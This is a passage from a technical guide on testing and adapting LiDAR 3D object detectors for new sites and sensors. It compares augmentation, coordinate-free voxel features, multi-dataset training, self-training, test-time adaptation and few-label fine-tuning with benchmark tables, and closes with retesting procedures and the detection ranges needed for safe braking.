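| SECOND, random scaling | 49.0 | 41.9 | 14.1 |
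| SECOND, three anchor sizes | 59.9 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| CenterPoint | 58.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| CenterPoint, random scaling | 53.3 | 34.5 | 16.6 |

Scaling raises SECOND's score on KITTI by 25 points but lowers it by 8 points on Waymo and nearly 5 on nuScenes. The drops are probably because cars in Waymo and nuScenes are almost the same size, so the sizes that scaling adds only make the box harder to predict. CenterPoint, which has no anchors, shows the same pattern. Without scaling, it does no better on KITTI than SECOND, so removing the anchors does not solve the size problem.

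Random scaling is worth using when the team expects cars at the new site to differ clearly in size from those in the training data. That expectation is already information about the target site, and *Domain Generalization of 3D Object Detection by Density-Resampling* (Li, Ma and Li, 2023) classifies random scaling as a method that needs target information. A tester should ask how the developers chose the scaling range, because a range chosen to include KITTI's car sizes makes a test on KITTI easier.

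Random beam deletion is a safer default for a move to a sparser sensor. Eskandar and colleagues kept half the beams in 30% of the training scans and a quarter in another 20%. For detectors trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, this raised the car scores of SECOND, PV-RCNN and VOTR-TSD by 3.1 to 3.6 points and their pedestrian scores by 2.4 to 4.8. PV-RCNN scored 24.0 for cars with beam deletion, slightly above its 23.0 with ST3D, which trains on unlabelled target scans.

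Taller voxels also help with sparse scans, because fewer of them are empty. On KITTI, raising the voxel height from 6.25 to 12.5 cm improved mAP on 16-beam scans by 3 to 7 points and changed it on full scans by no more than 3. For PV-RCNN trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, raising the height from 12.5 to 25 cm improved the score by only one point.

Ground-truth sampling, a common default that pastes labelled objects from other source scans into the current one, needs checking. On 32-beam KITTI it raised the cyclist scores of all three detectors tested by at least 10 points, but on 16-beam scans it cut PV-RCNN's pedestrian score from 27.1 to 14.5. Eskandar and colleagues suspect that the network learns the shapes of the pasted objects too closely. A team can repeat this comparison on its own thinned source scans, without data from the new site.

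#### Changing shapes and densities

*3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2022) deforms cars instead of resizing them. The method learns a set of small displacements that make a trained detector miss cars, then applies them to one randomly chosen object per training scan. Each point can move only along the line between it and the sensor, by at most about 30 cm, so the car still looks like something a LiDAR could record.

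When detectors were trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, this raised the car score at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5 from 40.9 to 44.6 for PointPillars, from 42.5 to 43.5 for SECOND, and from 49.8 to 56.1 for Part-A², a two-stage detector. Ordinary augmentation had contributed more. PointPillars scored 30.7 without augmentation, 37.9 with standard changes such as flips and rotations, and 40.9 once ground-truth sampling was added.

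Li and colleagues vary the beam density of the training scans. For each scan, their method randomly chooses to keep only every second or third beam, interpolate new beams between the existing ones, or leave the scan unchanged. For Voxel R-CNN, this raised the 3D mAP across cars, pedestrians and cyclists from 18.5 to 24.1 for transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, and from 9.4 to 11.0 for transfer from Waymo to nuScenes.

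Their full method raises the score by about one point at most, and it adjusts the network during the test. It thins each target scan, has the network restore the missing points, and updates the weights to reduce the restoration error before detecting objects. This needs no labels, but the final score is no longer for the detector the team trained. With five updates per scan, the method processed about four scans a second on one graphics card, which is too slow for a sensor that produces ten a second.

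### Removing absolute coordinates

Most detectors receive averaged point coordinates for each voxel, so the same patch of car door produces different input at 10 m and at 20 m. A network can also reduce its training error by learning that points at certain heights usually belong to cars, but this rule fails when the sensor's height changes.

Malić and colleagues report that a SECOND detector trained on KITTI confidently detected an aerial work platform in Waymo's data, although nothing similar appears in KITTI. They suspect that the detector reacted to points at particular heights, so it may have relied on the points' coordinates. Those coordinates are also redundant as inputs, since each voxel's place in the grid already fixes its position.

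Their method, GBlobs, short for Gaussian blobs, describes the points in each voxel without saying where the voxel is:

1. Take the N points p₁ to p_N in a voxel and compute their mean, μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ. Its nine entries describe how far the points spread along each axis and how these spreads are related.
3. Replace μ with an offset d in the voxel's own frame of reference. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the mean from itself, which always gives zero, so the offset is probably meant to start from the voxel's centre.
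4. Give the network the three numbers of d and the nine of Σ in place of the coordinates, and train it as usual.

KITTI's scanner puts about two rows of three points in a 10 × 10 × 15 cm voxel on the rear of a car 10 m ahead. The rows are 7 cm apart, and the points in each row are 3 cm apart. The variance of the points' coordinates is zero along the driving direction, 6 cm² across it and about 12 cm² vertically, which describes a flat, upright patch. If the car moves one lane to the left or the sensor is mounted higher, these variances stay nearly the same, but the mean coordinates change by metres.

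#### What it gains on each transfer

The table gives 3D AP for cars, then 3D mAP over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, for Voxel R-CNN with each method.

| Method | Waymo to KITTI | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default training | 19.3 / 46.8 | 28.8 / 21.1 | 19.1 / 9.4 |
| 3D-VField | 19.4 / 46.3 | 29.2 / 23.1 | 18.9 / 9.0 |
| Density resampling, full method | 20.2 / 46.7 | 33.1 / 25.2 | 22.3 / 11.3 |
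| GBlobs | 78.8 / 67.8 | 54.0 / 37.6 | 20.1 / 11.4 |

GBlobs has by far the highest scores on KITTI. When detectors are trained on Waymo, nearly all of the 21-point gain in mAP comes from cars, and pedestrians and cyclists gain less than 2 points each. When they are trained on nuScenes, all three classes gain at least 10 points. GBlobs also raised the car scores of PointPillars, SECOND and Part-A² by 8 to 14 points, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, when they were trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo.

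Most of the gain comes from leaving out the coordinates, and the covariance adds little. Malić and colleagues trained Voxel R-CNN on nuScenes with five different inputs and report these 3D mAP scores:

| Input | nuScenes (source) | nuScenes to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| Coordinates and covariance | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| Offset only | 21.8 | 36.0 |
| Covariance only | 21.1 | 37.6 |
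| Offset and covariance (GBlobs) | 21.9 | 37.6 |

The offset alone provides about 90% of the improvement. Adding the covariance while keeping the coordinates provides hardly any, so a team that adds local features to an existing detector without removing the coordinates will probably see little improvement.

The coordinate-free input also tolerates errors in the assumed sensor height. When Malić and colleagues skipped the usual height alignment between nuScenes and KITTI, the default detector's car score fell from 28.8 to 20.8 and its pedestrian score from 18.7 to 7.7. With GBlobs, the car score rose from 54.0 to 55.1 and the pedestrian score did not change. Both datasets come from sensors on car roofs, so the offset was probably small, and the result doesn't show that GBlobs would work with a sensor on a tall van.

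GBlobs is still weak on sparse scans. In nuScenes, 94% of occupied voxels contain only one or two points, too few to describe a shape. Voxel R-CNN trained on nuScenes scores 22.5 there. Measured against that score, GBlobs closes only 16% of the gap on the transfer from Waymo. Density resampling does better for cars and pedestrians on that transfer. Combining it with GBlobs would be an obvious experiment, but Malić and colleagues used only standard augmentation.

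GBlobs can hurt performance when the source data is sparse and the target data is sparser. A detector trained on nuScenes worked better with ordinary coordinates than with GBlobs on KITTI scans thinned to about the density of nuScenes or below.

#### Related work from 2026

*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) makes the training task harder without changing the input. During training, the network must also predict which parts of the surrounding space are empty, with merged source scans as the ground truth. In point-wise segmentation experiments, this raised mean IoU over ten classes from 45.0 to 52.5 on the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo and from 43.4 to 50.2 in the other direction, but all four transfers to or from KITTI got slightly worse. The experiments did not cover box detection, so it is unknown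 whether the method would improve it.

*Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) detects objects in 3D from radar and camera data. Its method varies the appearance of the training images and trains the detector to remain stable under the resulting changes in its internal features. The reported improvements between two radar datasets are not evidence about LiDAR detectors.

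### Training on several datasets

Training on several datasets might help a detector learn what they have in common instead of the quirks of one sensor. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) tested this idea on KITTI, ONCE, nuScenes and Waymo by training on three datasets at a time and testing on the fourth. The scores therefore measure direct transfer. They do not show whether joint training helps or hurts on datasets in the training mix.

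The multi-dataset training method made the labels compatible by sorting all objects into small, medium and large vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians. It divided Waymo's single vehicle class by volume. Each training round used the same number of scans from every dataset. The method also pasted objects from one dataset into scans from another. Every detector, whether trained on one dataset or three, processed about a million scans during training.

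The table gives the mAP of CenterPoint. The GBlobs column comes from Malić and colleagues, who repeated the design with their own input.

| Tested on | Best single source | Average single source | MDT3D | GBlobs, three sources | In-domain reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 43.0 (ONCE) | 29.9 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 28.8 (Waymo) | 16.5 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 7.2 (Waymo) | 4.9 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
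| Waymo | 13.0 (ONCE) | 5.6 | 6.4 | 23.8 | 40.2 |

The MDT3D paper reports an average of 38.2 for ONCE, but the class scores average 32.3, an error Malić and colleagues also point out. With the corrected figure, MDT3D beats the average single-source result on all four targets but beats the best single-source result on only two. It is still useful for a team that cannot tell in advance which source will suit its site.

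A team that knows its target domain may do better with one well-matched dataset than with a mixture. CenterPoint scored 55.5 for small vehicles on KITTI when trained on ONCE alone, 11.6 when trained on Waymo alone, and 35.2 when trained with MDT3D on ONCE, Waymo and nuScenes together. Adding Waymo and nuScenes, whose cars are larger, lowered the score by about 20 points. The mixture did better for pedestrians, scoring 48.0 compared with 33.5 for ONCE alone.

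Pooling scans from different datasets is not enough on its own to improve transfer. With ONCE as the target, a detector trained on an evenly balanced mixture without pasted objects scored 28.6, about the same as one trained on Waymo alone. Longer training helped the mixture more, and at 3.5 million scans the mixture scored 32.0, compared with 29.8 for Waymo alone.

The detector trained with GBlobs on three source datasets scores highest on every target except nuScenes. On KITTI, it scores higher than the detector trained on KITTI itself, although that detector's score is low because KITTI's training set is small. Malić and colleagues did not train on three sources with ordinary coordinates, so their results don't show how much the extra datasets contributed.

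*UniFlow* (2025) says it is notoriously hard to train a LiDAR detector on several datasets and have it outperform detectors trained on one, and suggests inconsistent labels as the reason. A varied mixture of datasets did transfer well for the paper's own task, estimating how each point moves between scans, which needs no object classes. Inconsistent labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. For *AutoExpert* (2025), researchers trained CenterPoint on Argoverse 2 data converted to the format and classes of nuScenes, and the detector still did very badly on nuScenes. They attribute this to the different sensors, though matching the class names would not have removed differences in how tightly annotators draw boxes.

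Pooling gave mixed results for segmentation too. Rist and colleagues found that adding KITTI to the nuScenes training data raised an ordinary network's score on unseen Waymo scans from 45.0 to 50.6. But a network trained on all three datasets scored 68.9 on Waymo, compared with 74.7 for one trained on Waymo alone. *LargeAD* (2025) instead pools several datasets for pretraining.

### What to ask when a supplier says a detector generalises

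A supplier can truthfully report a 20-point gain on an unseen dataset for a detector that will fail at the tester's site. These requests help to find out:

1. **A list of all data used.** It should include pretraining, pasted objects and any data used to choose anchors, scaling ranges or checkpoints. If the test dataset appears anywhere on the list, the result is not direct transfer.
2. **Confirmation that the weights stay fixed.** A detector that updates itself on target scans needs a separate test of its speed and stability, and its behaviour may change after approval.
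3. **A baseline trained by the supplier with the same code.** For cars on the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, ordinary Voxel R-CNN scored 7.5 in the experiments of Eskandar and colleagues, 19.0 in those of Li and colleagues and 28.8 in those of Malić and colleagues. Their training settings differ, and the spread is larger than the gain from most methods. A new method compared with someone else's weak baseline can look good for no reason.
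4. **Scores for each class, from above and in 3D, with the IoU threshold.** An average can hide a detector that improved only on cars.
5. **A transfer that resembles the planned one.** Success from Waymo to KITTI shows little about a move to a sparser sensor. *The RoboSense Challenge* notes that earlier work on adaptation mainly covers shifts between vehicle datasets, so a buyer with a delivery robot needs other evidence.
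6. **Results on the source and on at least two different targets.** Random scaling would look excellent in a report that showed only KITTI.
7. **Repeated training runs.** Without them, a difference of 2 or 3 points may be chance.

If the supplier can't provide most of this, the tester can ask for one run of the detector on data whose labels the supplier has never had. ParisLuco3D, whose annotations are withheld, is an option for European streets and a 32-beam sensor. A few labelled drives from the new site would be better.

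## Adapting to the new site and testing again

The options for improving a detector that transfers poorly differ mainly in the data they need from the new site. The simplest need only the average size of local cars, self-training needs unlabelled scans, fine-tuning needs a few labelled scans, and training a reference detector takes thousands of them. Wang and colleagues compared most of these options on the transfer from KITTI to Waymo, using 3D AP for cars at the moderate difficulty level.

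| Needed from Waymo | Method | 3D AP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Direct transfer | 12.3 |
| Mean car size | Add the size difference to every predicted box | 13.1 |
| Mean car size | Statistical normalisation | 49.4 |
| Ten labelled scans | Fine-tuning | 55.3 |
| 12,000 labelled scans | Training on Waymo (reference) | 67.9 |

### Correcting for car size

Statistical normalisation resizes the cars in the source scans and retrains the detector on them:

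1. Measure the mean length, width and height of cars in the source and target labels, and subtract. From KITTI to Waymo, the differences are 0.91, 0.49 and 0.26 m.
2. Add these differences to every car box in the source scans. A KITTI car 3.60 m long becomes 4.51 m long.
3. Stretch the points inside each box by the same proportions, here 1.25 times along the length, and put them back into the scan. The bottom of the box should stay on the road, because stretching a car about its centre would push its wheels 13 cm into the ground.
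4. Fine-tune the source-trained detector on the altered scans.

Adding the size differences to the detector's output instead takes one line of code, but it overcorrects wherever the predicted sizes have already moved towards the target's. For example, if the detector correctly predicts a height of 1.79 m for an average Waymo car, the shift raises it to 2.05 m. The box then needs a bird's-eye-view overlap of about 0.8 to pass a 3D overlap threshold of 0.7. For a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, the shift lowered 3D AP from 13.2 to 3.7.

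However, the shift often worked better than normalisation between American datasets. The shift raised the score from 53.2 to 60.8 for a detector trained on Lyft and tested on Waymo, while normalisation lowered it to 51.3. The average cars in these two datasets differ mainly in width, so Waymo's rule of including the mirrors probably explains much of the size difference. Like the shift, such a rule changes the boxes but not the points. A team with a few labelled scans can try both methods.

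The next table compares normalisation with fine-tuning on ten labelled scans for other transfers.

| Transfer | Direct | Normalisation | Ten labelled scans | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Argoverse | 22.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| KITTI to Lyft | 33.7 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 8.3 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.2 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 68.9 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 10.7 | 31.0 | 45.5 | 68.9 |
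| Waymo to nuScenes | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 21.2 |

When car sizes differ clearly between the training data and the new site, the average length, width and height of cars at the new site can help a detector about as much as ten labelled scans. Both methods made the detector worse when it was adapted from Waymo to nuScenes, where car sizes hardly differ. Normalisation can also do little for pedestrian detection, because average pedestrian height is between 1.75 and 1.84 m in all five datasets.

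The average car sizes have to follow the target's labelling rule. Using sales figures lowered the score by 26 points on Waymo, as the size diagnosis showed, but by only 5.5 on Lyft. Measuring local cars is safer. If their lengths have a standard deviation of 40 cm, measuring 100 cars gives the mean to within about 8 cm. At KITTI's four cars per scan, 100 boxes amount to roughly 25 labelled scans, which the team may as well use for fine-tuning too.

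### Self-training on unlabelled scans

In self-training, a detector labels the target scans itself and then trains on those pseudo-labels. ST3D, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, is the method that most later work compares itself with. It has five steps:

1. Train on the source data while multiplying the length, width and height of each car by separate random factors between 0.75 and 1.1.
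2. Run the detector on the unlabelled target scans. An extra output estimates each box's IoU with the real object, because the usual confidence score is a poor guide to how well a box fits.
3. Keep boxes with an estimated IoU of at least 0.6 as pseudo-labels. Treat anything below 0.25 as background, and leave the uncertain regions in between out of the training.
4. Merge the new pseudo-labels with those from the previous round. Where two boxes match, keep the one with the higher score. If an old box has no match, keep it the first time, ignore its region the second time and delete it the third.
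5. Retrain on the target scans with these labels, strengthening the augmentation as training proceeds, and return to step 2.

Yang and colleagues ran this for 30 passes over the target scans and updated the pseudo-labels every two passes. Their scores for adapting from Waymo to KITTI, measured on cars of moderate difficulty, show how much each part contributed.

| Training | From above | 3D |
|---|---|---|
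| Direct transfer | 67.6 | 27.5 |
| Random scaling only | 78.1 | 54.7 |
| Self-training only | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| Random scaling and self-training (ST3D) | 82.2 | 61.8 |
| Normalisation only | 79.0 | 59.2 |
| Normalisation and self-training | 85.8 | 73.4 |
| Reference | 83.3 | 73.5 |

Random scaling accounted for 27 of the 34 points ST3D gained in 3D. Its range of 0.75 to 1.1 suits this transfer, because shrinking an average Waymo car to KITTI's size takes factors of 0.77 to 0.86. Self-training added 7 points whether or not the detector had been trained with scaling, but 14 when it started from a detector trained on size-normalised cars.

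The near tie with the reference is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and colleagues trained all their detectors with coarse voxels and no ground-truth sampling to save memory and time. With finer voxels and ground-truth sampling, the reference reached 81.9. The adapted detector might also have improved with these settings, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

#### How errors reinforce themselves

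Each round of self-training treats the previous round's pseudo-labels as correct, even when they are wrong. With self-training alone, the detector found most of KITTI's cars but drew boxes that were too large, and then trained on those boxes. The row for self-training alone shows that its bird's-eye-view score rose by 8 points, but its 3D score stayed below 35.

Missed objects cause a similar problem. Suppose the target scans contain 100 pedestrians, and the detector gives 40 of them a score above 0.6, 30 a score between 0.25 and 0.6, and the other 30 a lower score or no box at all. The next round trains the network to treat those last 30 as background, so it will probably score similar pedestrians even lower. A signpost that scores 0.65 is labelled as a pedestrian in the training data.

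The threshold is therefore a compromise. For cars, with normalisation, lowering the upper threshold from 0.6 to 0.25 cut the 3D score from 73.4 to 68.0 by admitting false boxes. Raising it to 0.7 cut the score to 66.2 because too few boxes remained. A threshold that suits cars may leave hardly any cyclists, who return fewer points and appear less often in the source data. In the Japanese taxi-to-bus test, pseudo-labels harmed detection of the small classes. After each round, a team should count the pseudo-labels per class and distance, and draw a few dozen over the scans. If the number of cyclists falls from round to round, self-training is teaching the detector to miss them.

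More rounds of pseudo-labelling cannot correct a difference in labelling rules. A Waymo-trained detector keeps including cars' mirrors in its pseudo-labels. Lyft's annotators also left out many cars at the sides of the road, so when the detector finds those cars, they count as false positives and lower its measured precision.

### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation updates the detector while it is working. The detector predicts boxes for each batch of incoming scans and uses the same batch to adjust its weights slightly, without labels or a separate training period. Li, Hu and Duan compared several such methods in *FIND* (November 2026). Tent (2021) adjusts the network's normalisation layers so that its predictions become more confident. CoTTA takes pseudo-labels from a slowly changing average of the network's weights, and MOS combines saved checkpoints.

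FIND splits the shape formed by the points in each predicted box into coarse and fine components, much as an equaliser splits sound into frequencies. The stable components, which vary little from one object to the next, also tend to differ less between datasets. One copy of the detector produces pseudo-labels from the points that carry the stable components. A second copy learns to reproduce those labels from scans in which the unstable components have been randomly exaggerated or weakened.

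The table gives 3D AP for moderate-difficulty cars, with the same detector design as in the ST3D experiments above. The times are for one fast graphics card.

| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 13.8 | 26.7 | – |
| Tent | 19.3 | 34.6 | 88 ms |
| CoTTA | 47.6 | 35.3 | 179 ms |
| MOS | 51.1 | 64.2 | 3,088 ms |
| FIND | 54.7 | 67.1 | 194 ms |
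| Reference | 73.5 | 73.5 | – |

FIND has the best scores, though on the transfer from nuScenes it barely beats the 54.1 that ST3D reached in 2021 with 30 passes over the data. KITTI's scanner delivers a scan every 100 ms, so of the methods in the table only Tent could keep up. Li and colleagues also processed scans in batches of eight, so on a vehicle the first scan of each batch would wait 0.7 s for the last.

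The results for pedestrians and cyclists are less clear. FIND had the best score for cars in all three transfers, but another method did better in two of the six cases for pedestrians and cyclists. Even for cars, FIND led MOS by only 0.9 points from Waymo to nuScenes.

Adaptation can also lower accuracy, and a vehicle on the road has no labels for measuring the loss. Li and colleagues ran Waymo-trained detectors on KITTI scans with eight kinds of simulated fault, such as fog, motion blur and missing echoes. Under motion blur, the adaptation method Tent lowered the car score from 10.2 to 7.4. On scans altered to imitate a different sensor, Tent and another method, CoTTA, both scored about a point below the unadapted detector. A third method, FIND, scored higher than the unadapted detector for all eight faults, but its average of 34.0 was half its score on clean KITTI scans.

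### Choosing ten scans to label

Winter and colleagues asked how far a detector can get with very few labels if the team chooses the scans well. Their method looks for scans that contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects:

1. Run the source-trained detector on all target scans. For each detected box, take the activations of one layer inside the network, set the larger half to 1 and the rest to 0.
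2. Count the digits in which this pattern differs from the most similar pattern of a labelled source object. A low count means a familiar object.
3. For each scan, compute the entropy H = −Σ π(k) log π(k), where π(k) is the share of boxes with a count of k. Four boxes with the same count give an entropy of 0, and four with different counts give 1.39.
4. Shortlist the scans with the highest entropy. Pick the one with the highest product of entropy and average difference from the scans already picked, both rescaled, and repeat until the budget is used up.

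Before fine-tuning, they also matched the source scans to the target's point density and normalised the car sizes. The table shows PV-RCNN's 3D AP for cars. CMT is a self-training method from 2024.

| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 37.3 | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| ST3D, no labels | 70.9 | 64.8 | 23.0 |
| CMT, no labels | 75.5 | 74.5 | 26.4 |
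| 10 labelled scans | 78.2 | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| 100 labelled scans | 80.9 | 82.2 | 32.1 |
| Reference | 84.7 | 84.7 | 35.5 |

Adapting with ten labelled scans scored higher than both unsupervised methods on all three transfers. The margins are uncertain, because the ST3D scores come from the original paper, where direct transfer from Waymo to KITTI scored 22.0 instead of 29.2. Such differences in set-up could explain a 3-point lead over CMT, but probably not a 14-point lead over ST3D.

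The selection method contributed only a small part of the gain. When a detector trained on Waymo was adapted to nuScenes with ten scans, fine-tuning and size normalisation raised the score from 19.2 to 24.7, density matching raised it to 27.5, and selection raised it to 29.6. With 100 scans, selection added half a point. Choosing scans at random is riskier when there are only a few. In separate tests, another detector, TED, also trained on Waymo, scored 78.5, 80.9 and 83.3 with three random sets of ten KITTI scans, and 85.2 to 85.6 with three sets of 100. A team that can label 100 scans does not need an elaborate selection method, as long as the scans come from different streets and times of day.

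A few labels also improved pedestrian detection. With ten labeled scans, pedestrian AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 2.9 to 43.3 for the nuScenes-to-KITTI transfer, from 46.7 to 51.4 for Waymo-to-KITTI, and from 6.3 to 12.9 for Waymo-to-nuScenes. Both KITTI results were higher than the 34.4 of a detector trained on KITTI, which has few pedestrians. Winter and colleagues did not test cyclists.

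#### Forgetting the source

Fine-tuning a detector on target data can severely reduce its accuracy on the source data. The table gives TED's car scores on its source data before and after ordinary fine-tuning on ten target scans.

| Source | Before | After fine-tuning on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.0 | 51.8 (Waymo), 17.7 (nuScenes) |
| Waymo | 67.2 | 17.6 (KITTI), 5.7 (nuScenes) |
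| nuScenes | 26.0 | 11.1 (Waymo), 5.1 (KITTI) |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the Waymo-trained detector's score fell only from 78.7 to 57.3 after fine-tuning on KITTI. Much of the loss therefore comes from boxes that fit less well, as expected from a detector that has adapted to smaller cars.

Winter and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the weights close to their original values. The first, L2-SP, adds a penalty to the training loss, α‖w − w₀‖², which grows as the weights w move away from the source weights w₀. The second reduces the learning rate to zero during training, and the third keeps it small throughout. L2-SP raised the target score from 82.0 to 85.0 when transferring from Waymo to KITTI and from 14.4 to 20.2 when transferring from KITTI to nuScenes, but made no difference from KITTI to Waymo. The researchers chose the penalty and learning rates separately for each transfer,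 which may have inflated the results. They did not report source scores for any of the three methods, so it is still unknown how much forgetting the methods prevent.

Better evidence supports mixing source scans into the fine-tuning. When Winter and colleagues used ten scans each from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, the KITTI-trained detector still scored 83.0 on KITTI and the Waymo-trained one still scored 35.3 on Waymo. But the mixture lowered accuracy at the new site. The KITTI-trained detector scored 29.9 on Waymo, compared with 46.0 after fine-tuning on Waymo scans alone. If the vehicle's computer can load different weights for different places, a separate detector for each site avoids this compromise.

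### Labels or unsupervised adaptation?

For a single site, labelling scans by hand is usually better than using pseudo-labels. According to *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection*, annotating one scan can take more than 100 seconds. At two minutes each, ten scans take 20 minutes and 100 take a little over three hours. The team needs annotators for its test drives anyway, and the extra labels will follow the same rules as the test labels. Hand labels also correct the detector's confident mistakes, which pseudo-labels cannot do.

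However, a small set of labelled scans still has to include the rare classes. KITTI's training set has about one cyclist for every five scans, so ten scans chosen at random at that rate would contain about two. The team should search its recordings for scans with cyclists, or any other class it is short of. The labelled set will then no longer reflect normal traffic, which the team should accept, but the test drives still have to reflect it.

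The case for unsupervised adaptation is stronger when there are many sites. A company that opens fifty depots may not want fifty labelling projects, and the mixed fine-tuning results suggest that a single labelled set shared by all of them would work less well at each site. Unlabelled drives also contain thousands of situations that ten labelled scans miss. In some places, privacy rules or a customer's contract may prevent annotators from seeing the recordings. Labelled test data is still necessary, because you can't tell from a detector's own confidence whether self-training has helped.

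The team can also combine the two approaches by starting self-training from a detector fine-tuned on 100 labelled scans. This detector should produce better pseudo-labels than the original one, especially for box size. The team would keep the result only if it improves the scores on labelled drives set aside for development. If car sizes are similar but the new sensor is much sparser, matching the point density should come before either approach.

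### Testing again

Adaptation changes the detector, so its earlier scores no longer apply. The retest needs target drives that were not used in the adaptation. This excludes even drives that supplied only unlabelled scans for self-training, because the detector has already trained on those streets and parked cars. If the team uses the results of a failed retest to improve the detector, those drives become development data and the next retest needs new ones, so it helps to record spare drives at the start.

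The team should rescore every class and distance range, not only those it tried to improve. Fine-tuning on ten Waymo scans raised the KITTI-trained detector's score from 14.0 to 74.1 within 30 m, but only from 12.0 to 24.3 beyond 50 m. An average over all cars would hide how little detection improved at long range, and a drop in a small class is even easier to miss. Before the retest, the team should write down how large a drop it will accept in each group.

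If the vehicle still operates at the source site, the retest should include source data, because the forgetting results show that fine-tuning on only ten scans can severely reduce performance there. A fleet that uses different weights at each site should also test that each vehicle loads the right ones.

A detector that adapts during the drive is harder to test because its weights keep changing. KITTI's object benchmark consists of separate scans, so FIND's scores do not measure how accuracy changes over hours of continuous driving. A tester can start each test drive from the same saved weights, feed in the scans in their recorded order, and compare scores from the beginning and end of the drive. If accuracy declines, the vehicle should return to the saved weights at regular intervals. Either way, it should start every trip from those weights, as in the test.

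Changes to the sensor also call for a new test. A firmware update may alter the intensity scale, the noise filter, or which echoes the sensor reports when one pulse returns several, even though the sensor looks the same. Replaying recordings of old test drives cannot reveal such a change, because they contain the old firmware's output.

| Change | Replay labelled drives? | Record and label new drives? |
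|---|---|---|
| Detector weights, thresholds or crop limits | Yes | Only if the old drives influenced the change |
| Sensor firmware or settings | Not sufficient | Yes |
| New sensor model, position or vehicle | Not sufficient | Yes, with the full test |
| Same sensor model, replaced after a fault | Not sufficient | A short drive, after calibration |

Before and after a firmware update, the team can record the same parked cars from the same spot and compare the points per object and the intensity histograms. If these match, a smaller labelled test is reasonable. For example, 138 independent objects are enough to measure a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. If the recordings differ, the team has to repeat the full test. Manufacturers sometimes combine several changes in one update, so the team should keep the old firmware available until the new test is complete.

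## Deciding whether the detector may be used at the site

A good AP on scans from the new site does not show that the vehicle can drive there safely. AP averages over all labelled objects of a class, so a pedestrian on the far pavement 60 m away counts as much as one stepping off the kerb 15 m ahead. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them close enough to the vehicle's path to matter, and two detectors each miss 100. Both have a recall of 90%, and their AP may be almost the same. But if the first misses only distant pedestrians, it finds all 50 near the path, while the second could miss 20 of them.

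AP also treats every scan separately, so it doesn't show whether a detector keeps missing the same person. A detector with 90% recall might miss each pedestrian in one scan out of ten, at random moments, and tracking software can bridge such short gaps. But a detector with the same recall might instead miss the same one of ten pedestrians in every scan, perhaps someone in a wheelchair, and the vehicle would never react to that person.

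### How far ahead the detector has to work

The required range depends on how fast the vehicle drives and how hard it can brake. A vehicle with speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

d = v t + v² / (2a)

A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 78 m from 100 km/h. Wang and colleagues scored only cars within 70 m, so a test with the same limit cannot show whether a detector is good enough for driving at 100 km/h.

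The detector has to find an object somewhat earlier than this. If the tracking software needs three detections in a row at ten scans a second, it adds 0.2 s. The scanner may also sit 2 m behind the front bumper, and the vehicle should stop 2 m short of the object. The range needed in the table includes these allowances. The last column gives the distance a pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s while the vehicle stops, so the team has to include pedestrians within that distance of either side of the vehicle's path.

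| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Range needed at 6 m/s² | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 13 m | 16 m | 3.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 31 m | 30 m | 4.5 m |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 110 m | 88 m | 8.0 m |

The detector needs a longer range if the vehicle brakes gently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, sets a target limit of 4 m/s² on deceleration during a controlled stop after a fault or on leaving the ODD. For vehicles with standing passengers, the general limit is 2.4 m/s², except in situations such as emergencies. A shuttle braking at 2.4 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 47 m to stop, twice the distance of an emergency stop.

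The detector must cover a wider zone at junctions. A vehicle at 50 km/h needs 3.0 s to stop, including the tracking delay, and a crossing car at the same speed covers 42 m in that time. When the vehicle is 30 m from the crossing point and the car is 42 m from it, the car is 54° to one side of straight ahead. This is outside the 90° view that KITTI's annotators labelled, which extends 45° to each side.

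The team can also calculate the vehicle's maximum speed from the distance up to which it accepts the detector. In the Ulm test, the detector missed the second car much more often beyond 20 m. If the team sets that distance at 20 m, the vehicle can drive at no more than 37 km/h. The team may therefore be able to lower the speed limit in the ODD instead of rejecting the detector. If the site requires higher speeds, the sensor may make it unsuitable. By the earlier formula, a pedestrian 88 m away returns about six points to KITTI's scanner and one to the nuScenes scanner, and no adaptation method can make a detector recognise a pedestrian reliably from a single point.

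### Measuring the errors that affect braking

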